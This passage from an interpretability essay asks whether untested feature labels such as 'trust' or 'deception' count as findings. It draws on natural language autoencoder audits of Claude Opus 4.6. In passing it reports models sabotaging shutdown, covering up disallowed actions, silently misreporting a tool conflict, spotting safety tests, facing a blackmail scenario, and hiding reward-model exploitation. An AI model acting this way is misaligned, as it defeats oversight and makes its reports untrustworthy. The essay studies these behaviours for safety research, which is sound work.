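Wording could also explain the circuit's good score on the first 400 conversations. In the matched set, the circuit fires in 96% of polite and agreeable conversations and 16% of the others. Suppose that 172 of the original 200 high-trust users were polite and agreeable, but only 10 of the 200 low-trust users were. A circuit that fired at these rates would fire in about 170 high-trust conversations and 40 low-trust ones, even if it did not respond to trust.

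In the matched set, the warning system would warn 47 of the 50 polite users who distrust the assistant but fail to warn 39 of the 50 curt users who trust it.

### Testing the model's estimate by intervention

The failure counts against the claim that the circuit predicts the user's actual trust, but the circuit might still carry the model's estimate of that trust. If the estimate is too high for polite users who doubt the model, a circuit that carries it should activate for them too. The questionnaire can't settle this because it measures what the user thinks.

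An interchange intervention between two conversations can. After each swap of the circuit's activations, the researcher asks the model whether the user is sceptical or trusting, and whether the user is polite. She uses 100 pairs of conversations of each kind:

| Source of the activations | Conversation that receives them | Prediction if the circuit carries estimated trust | Prediction if it carries polite agreement |
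|---|---|---|---|
| A user the model calls trusting | An equally polite and agreeable user the model calls sceptical | The model now calls the user trusting | Few answers change |
| A polite, agreeable user the model calls sceptical | A curt, disagreeing user the model also calls sceptical | Few answers change | The model now calls the user polite |

As a baseline, she repeats the experiment with 100 random groups of eight heads from the same layers. The label "estimated trust" passes only if the equally polite pairs produce the predicted answer at least half the time, and more often than they do with at least 95 of the 100 random groups. Comparing with zero would be too easy a test, because even random directions changed many answers in the study by Holmov and colleagues. Their trained directions also affected attributes they weren't meant to. In the Llama model, steering one attribute changed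 78% of the answers about it on average, but also 37% of the answers about the others. The researcher therefore asks about politeness as well as trust.

Her matched data suggest that the label will fail here too. The circuit fires in almost all polite and agreeable conversations, regardless of the user's level of trust, so swapping its activations between two such conversations will probably change little. If swaps from polite to curt users also change nothing, the circuit may detect polite agreement without affecting the model's representation of the user, just as the names at the end of prompts had no effect on answers.

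For now, the data support the narrower label "fires when the user is polite and agrees with the assistant, in English conversations about practical advice". The researcher found this pattern in the matched set, so she needs to test it on new conversations, including polite disagreement, such as "Thank you, but I don't think that's right", and curt agreement, such as "Fine. Next question." If the circuit fires on only one of these, she will have to revise the label to mention only politeness or only agreement.

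## Should an undefined label count as a finding?

The researcher studying user trust needed 600 conversations and a questionnaire to learn that her label was wrong. Few labels get that much attention, and most have no stated test at all. The argument against treating these labels as findings has four premises:

1. Other people act on labels.
2. Without a stated criterion, no observation could show that a label is false.
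3. A label's plausibility to a reader is weak evidence that it is right.
4. Stating a criterion makes labels more reliable, at a cost that researchers can bear.

Therefore, a label without a stated criterion should count only as a hypothesis.

In this argument, a finding is a claim that other people can rely on without repeating the work. The conclusion leaves researchers free to publish hypotheses and follow them up. It depends on the unstated assumption that nobody should rely on a claim that no evidence could have overturned. That assumption is reasonable, because a claim that fits every possible result gives no reason to expect one result over another.

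### Acting on labels

People build on labels that others wrote. For example, Berg and colleagues relied on features that already had labels about deception when they argued about whether a model's claims of experience are honest.

Labels may soon matter more outside research too. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components and explaining how these work together. The team now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This includes detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

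One reason for the change is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking", and that the public needs clear explanations of the causes. Most people can't check whether the label "concealment" accurately describes a feature.

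Most labels never get that far, however. A researcher who has noticed ten features that fire on evasive answers needs something to call them, and having to define each one could end the search too early. Gupta and colleagues accept this defence of exploratory work, as long as authors clearly say the work is exploratory. But that warning can easily get lost. A researcher may call a label a first guess in a paper, while a database lists it in the same form as a label that passed a dozen tests. A note beside each label, giving either the test it passed or the word "untested", would let researchers keep their loose names and still warn later readers.

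A more serious worry is that waiting for proper findings could be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after their harms were apparent. If a feature labelled "plans to escape" becomes active during a model's final safety tests, the developer shouldn't have to define planning before acting.

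But the argument doesn't ask anyone to ignore hypotheses. It makes sense to act on a warning when:

chance that the warning is right × harm avoided > cost of acting

Delaying for a week at a cost of $1 million to avoid a possible $200 million of harm is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 0.5% chance of being right. A mere hypothesis can meet that standard. Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish precaution, which applies to how people act under uncertainty, from rigour, which applies to how they describe it.

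The formula requires a probability, which is hard to estimate for an undefined label. Large dictionaries tend to include features with alarming labels, because models learn from text about crime and deceit. If any activation of such a feature justified a delay, developers would have to delay every model and would probably start ignoring the warnings.

### Whether a vague label can be refuted

The second premise is false if taken literally. Ronge and colleagues found good evidence against the label "references to coffee" when the feature fired on "coffin". Nobody had stated a criterion for the label, but none was needed because everyone knows roughly what "coffee" refers to.

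Common usage helps less with a word like "awareness". Gupta and colleagues describe two benchmarks for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. One consists of tasks for an agent on a Linux system, and the other is mostly questions. A feature might predict success on one and not the other, and readers could not tell from the label "situational awareness" which result matters.

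An author can also explain away a failure. In a study of self-preservation, Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when they were instructed to allow shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish a task. Suppose an author labels a feature "self-preservation" because it is active during the sabotage, and a critic shows that it is inactive when the model has no task left. The author could reply that the model preserves itself only when it has something left to do. The critic's result would have refuted the label if the author had written beforehand that the feature must also be active when no task remains.

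The premise should therefore be weakened to the claim that, without a stated criterion, a researcher who proposes an abstract label can usually find a way to keep it. This is enough for the argument, but it means that "deception" needs a definition much more than "coffee" does.

Some people defend abstract words such as "deception" because policymakers and the public understand them at once, whereas a technical substitute could obscure an urgent risk. Gupta and colleagues would keep the word but have researchers define it in each study, for instance as false statements that increase a model's reward when the model has access to the correct information. The definition adds one sentence, so leaving it out saves little.

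### Plausible labels and unfamiliar concepts

Labels for reasoning and deception that looked right have failed careful tests, but many other plausible labels are probably correct. The experts who used Kim and colleagues' tool put about half of one SAE's features in the well-explained category. How much a label's plausibility adds to this depends on how often wrong labels are plausible too. Suppose half of all labels are right, and a reader finds 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones plausible. Then:

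share of plausible labels that are right = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 58%

Learning that a label is plausible raises the chance that it is right only from 50% to 58%. If the reader found only 10% of the wrong labels plausible, the chance would rise to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but the first case is probably closer to the truth for machine-written labels, because language models can write a sensible phrase for almost any group of texts.

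A reader's judgment also relies on concepts people already have, and the model may use others. According to the strong feature hypothesis, everything a model represents has its own direction in activation space, and each direction has a meaning that people can state without knowing the rest of the model. If this were true, a long enough list of labelled features would describe the whole model, and people could check each feature for danger. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that many concepts correspond to directions, but the strong hypothesis is much more doubtful.

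Some of the doubt about labels concerns steps inside a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count. If a model does something similar, the count may not correspond to anything in the text it reads or writes. A labelling model given texts on which this counter is active will still produce a phrase, which will be wrong.

A list of accurate labels can also fail to show how the model works. A model that represents three colours and three shapes separately needs six directions. A large SAE might instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". All nine labels would be accurate, but the list would not show that the model handles colour and shape separately. Some knowledge may not have a direction. A chess program could move knights correctly without storing the rule anywhere, if correct moves result from many smaller calculations.

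This seems to count against requiring definitions, because a researcher who has to define an unfamiliar component may force it into the nearest familiar concept or give up on it. However, an undefined label also uses familiar words, and it makes the mismatch harder to notice. A definition can instead describe what the component does in the computation. For the counter, the test might be that its activation rises by a fixed amount with each repetition, and that changing the activation changes when the model stops. Researchers may still neglect components they can't yet think of a test for. Keeping those components in the catalogue under a number, or with a label marked as untested, would reduce that risk.

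Cammarata thinks the mismatch between human concepts and a model's own units is smaller than most researchers believe. In his example, a neuron for the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of these cases it was detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the analysis tool had missed because it covered only earlier text. This mismatch came from the test and disappeared when someone looked at the output. A hidden counter would be harder to deal with, because researchers would first have to think of the right concept.

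### Cost, and optimising for the test

Stating and running a test for every label by hand would take far too long. At one hour per feature, a million features would take one person 500 years of full-time work. AI agents could do much of this, and Cammarata recommends running experiments on neurons and circuits "at agentic scale", but people would still need to check that the agents had tested the right thing. The work is manageable if researchers define only the labels that they or others want to rely on. Under the conclusion, all the other labels can remain hypotheses.

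The evidence that stated criteria improve reliability is mostly indirect. Huang and colleagues, and later Ma and colleagues, found problems with plausible labels after writing down how a correct label should behave. But a criterion helps people compare results only if it is detailed enough. Gupta and colleagues show this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data makes it misbehave more widely. They scored the same answers with several versions of an automated judge, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted.

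People may also optimise for a fixed test, and Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will become less useful once it is a target. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a related problem in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In 2024 the team judged SAEs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with few active features. SAE designs improved on this measure, but the team could not say how small the error had to be, or what it could learn about a model from a smaller error. It learned more from testing SAEs on specific tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found that this was mostly false.

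This is a good reason not to judge every label by one score. Cammarata similarly treats his own estimate of how many neurons are understandable as a rough guide, not something to optimise. A test written for a single label is less likely to become a target, because few people would train an SAE just to pass the test for "days of the week". Researchers can also hold back a second test that they didn't use to choose the label. If they left the criterion out, they would optimise for what readers find convincing instead.

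### Useful readings without definitions

The argument faces its hardest challenge from a method that defines none of its descriptions and has still helped to find real faults. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models at Anthropic. The first model, the verbaliser, turns one activation into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone:

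text = verbaliser(h)

ĥ = reconstructor(text)

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This method uses ordinary language as the intermediate step, whereas an SAE uses a list of numbers. The method's two models both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

L doesn't reward text for being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became increasingly garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on short passages by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a given text. The later readings were legible, but because the verbaliser had learned to write things that sound like a model's thoughts, sounding that way is no evidence that a reading is right. Explained variance was typically 0.3 to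 0.4 after this initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the readings helped explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the readings referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the readings mentioned the right language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

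Nobody had defined "the model thinks the user is Russian", and probably nobody could have in advance, because the researchers didn't yet know what to look for. They could have used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer specific questions about activations, but asking whether the model thought the user was Russian would have suggested an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple changes to a question's wording moved such oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

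In another case, Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's output. The researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The readings suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features affect an output, supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem and influenced the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 did. The readings also referred to deception, but only at the misreported result, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph is good evidence for the early calculation, but it doesn't test the team's interpretation of the references to deception.

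The team also changed the model's behaviour by editing readings. In a toy experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the readings, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and steered with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, which is evidence that the readings had captured something the model used. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

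### From readings to a measure

Anthropic also wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it didn't say so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The model declined to blackmail him and expressed no suspicion in the transcript examined. But one reading contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

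Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned such remarks into a measure by taking readings at 50 random tokens in each transcript and having a language model judge whether each reading referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one reading referred to one. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 readings.

They couldn't observe what the model believed, so they predicted how the measure should behave if it tracked that belief. It should be higher in evaluations than in real use, go up or down when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. The results broadly matched all three predictions, although several of the differences produced by more realistic prompts were small enough to be noise.

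The measure was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never voiced suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions it was 4% (2 of 50). With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scored only slightly above 5% may not differ from normal use. But both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests that false alarms are rarer than 4%.

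This work follows Cronbach and Meehl's approach, in which several successful predictions stand in for a criterion that nobody can observe. It also gives "evaluation awareness" a stated procedure and a threshold. The researchers got the idea from the undefined readings and defined a measure before drawing their general conclusion. In this case, valuing usefulness is compatible with requiring a definition.

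The known errors are a good reason to keep treating individual readings as hypotheses. For a text about Korean historical records, one reading included a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. These checks cover only claims about the input, which researchers can look up, not claims about the model's thinking.

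The awareness measure also has limits. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a judge looking for openly stated suspicion. Even readings taken right next to the model's statement of suspicion didn't mention it. The researchers also warn that a score of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which may lead someone who reads only the title to expect more than the method can deliver.

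*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the method fails for both understanding and monitoring models. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular phrase, and the verbaliser may output the thoughts a monitor is looking for when they aren't in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. These are strong objections to relying on a single reading, but they are weaker when a reading leads to something people can check, such as a faulty training example.

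The method was also useful in an auditing exercise. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide this. AI agents then had to find the root cause of its behaviour. Agents given the readings could succeed without seeing any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But when agents could search only the pretraining data, ordinary search worked well and the readings added nothing. The readings also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

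The verbaliser in this exercise began as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights contained knowledge of the biases. It may have added some of this knowledge itself when it described an activation. That hardly matters to an auditor who wants to discover what the model knows, so the exercise still supports the method as an auditing tool. It gives much weaker support to individual descriptions, such as a claim that a particular activation represents "reward-model bias".

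### Three standards for accepting a label

Under the strict requirement, a label counts as a finding only if it has a stated test and has passed it. The other two standards are that the evidence should match the claim, and that a tool should be judged by how well it performs on a task.

Gupta and colleagues favour matching the evidence to the claim, and they distinguish three levels:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it can justify |
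|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | In a given setting, and as judged by a given evaluator, a behaviour occurs at a certain rate | Monitoring, further investigation, or disclosure in a model's documentation |
| Functional | The behaviour reliably has a safety-relevant effect in realistic conditions | A stronger case for restricting deployment or regulating the model |
| Causal-mechanistic | A particular factor causes the behaviour, and tests have addressed other explanations | Safety arguments that must hold under new conditions |

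These levels need not be reached in order. For example, researchers can identify the cause of a behaviour before anyone knows whether the behaviour does harm. If a claim concerns an effect on people, such as misleading them, functional evidence will usually have to include some testing with people. The uses in the table are only a guide, because the right standard also depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would do more harm.

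Gupta and colleagues wrote the levels for claims about a model's behaviour, but they can also be applied to labels. "This feature fires on 90% of news articles about floods" is a descriptive claim, comparable to behavioural evidence. "This feature makes the model lie" is a causal claim, so it needs an intervention and a statement of the assumptions that Lin and Liu want authors to disclose. Even behavioural evidence requires an operational definition, so this standard is closer to the strict requirement than it first appears. It also requires authors to narrow a label when the evidence supports only part of it.

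*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging research by its performance on tasks that stand in for a real goal. A task is suitable if success on it should make researchers believe they are closer to that goal. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

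The vector helped expose a problem with the tests. But treating 8% as a sign of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test assumes that the vector's label is right, meaning that the vector changes that suspicion and little else. If subtracting it also makes the model less cautious, the steering itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour.

Goodhart's law is a problem for this standard too. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* largely supports the approach, but warns that the more researchers optimise for a task, the further it may drift from the goal it represents. A commenter on the DeepMind essay worries about discoveries with no foreseeable use, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their work would change the world. The essay does allow curiosity-driven research, provided that researchers eventually check it against a task.

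The standards give different verdicts on some familiar cases:

| Case | Strict requirement | Evidence matched to the claim | Performance on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "References to coffee", with only the texts used to write the label | Hypothesis | Accepts "fires on these texts" and nothing wider | No verdict until someone uses the label |
| Readings that mention Russian before the model switches to it | Hypothesis until someone states how to count the mentions | Accepts that the mentions come first, but wants an intervention before accepting that a belief about the user caused the switch | Accepts them as useful, because they led to the faulty training data |
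| "Refusal direction" | Accepts it for harmful requests if the author states how to count refusals | Accepts it as a cause of refusing harmful requests, but not of all refusals | Accepts it for controlling such refusals |
| A "deception" probe that catches most lies but also fires on recited lines | Depends on whether the stated test includes recited lines | Accepts it as a detector of the kinds of lie tested, but not of an intention to deceive | Accepts it wherever recited lines are rare |

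Researchers would take longest to accept the readings about Russian under the strict requirement, but this would have hindered the audit little. They needed only a hypothesis to search the training data, and the examples they found were evidence in their own right. Judging by the task lets researchers accept the readings sooner, but it can also lead them to accept a false explanation that happens to be useful. For example, the faulty training examples could have caused the language switches even if the model had formed no belief about the user.

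The deception probe shows that a researcher can meet the strict requirement by choosing an easy test. Matching the evidence to the claim partly prevents this, since a test on ordinary lies would not justify the words "intends to deceive". But someone still has to decide how much a word implies. Gupta and colleagues treat language about intentions or mechanisms as a causal claim unless the writer has explicitly scaled it back, so whoever chose the word is responsible for justifying or qualifying it.
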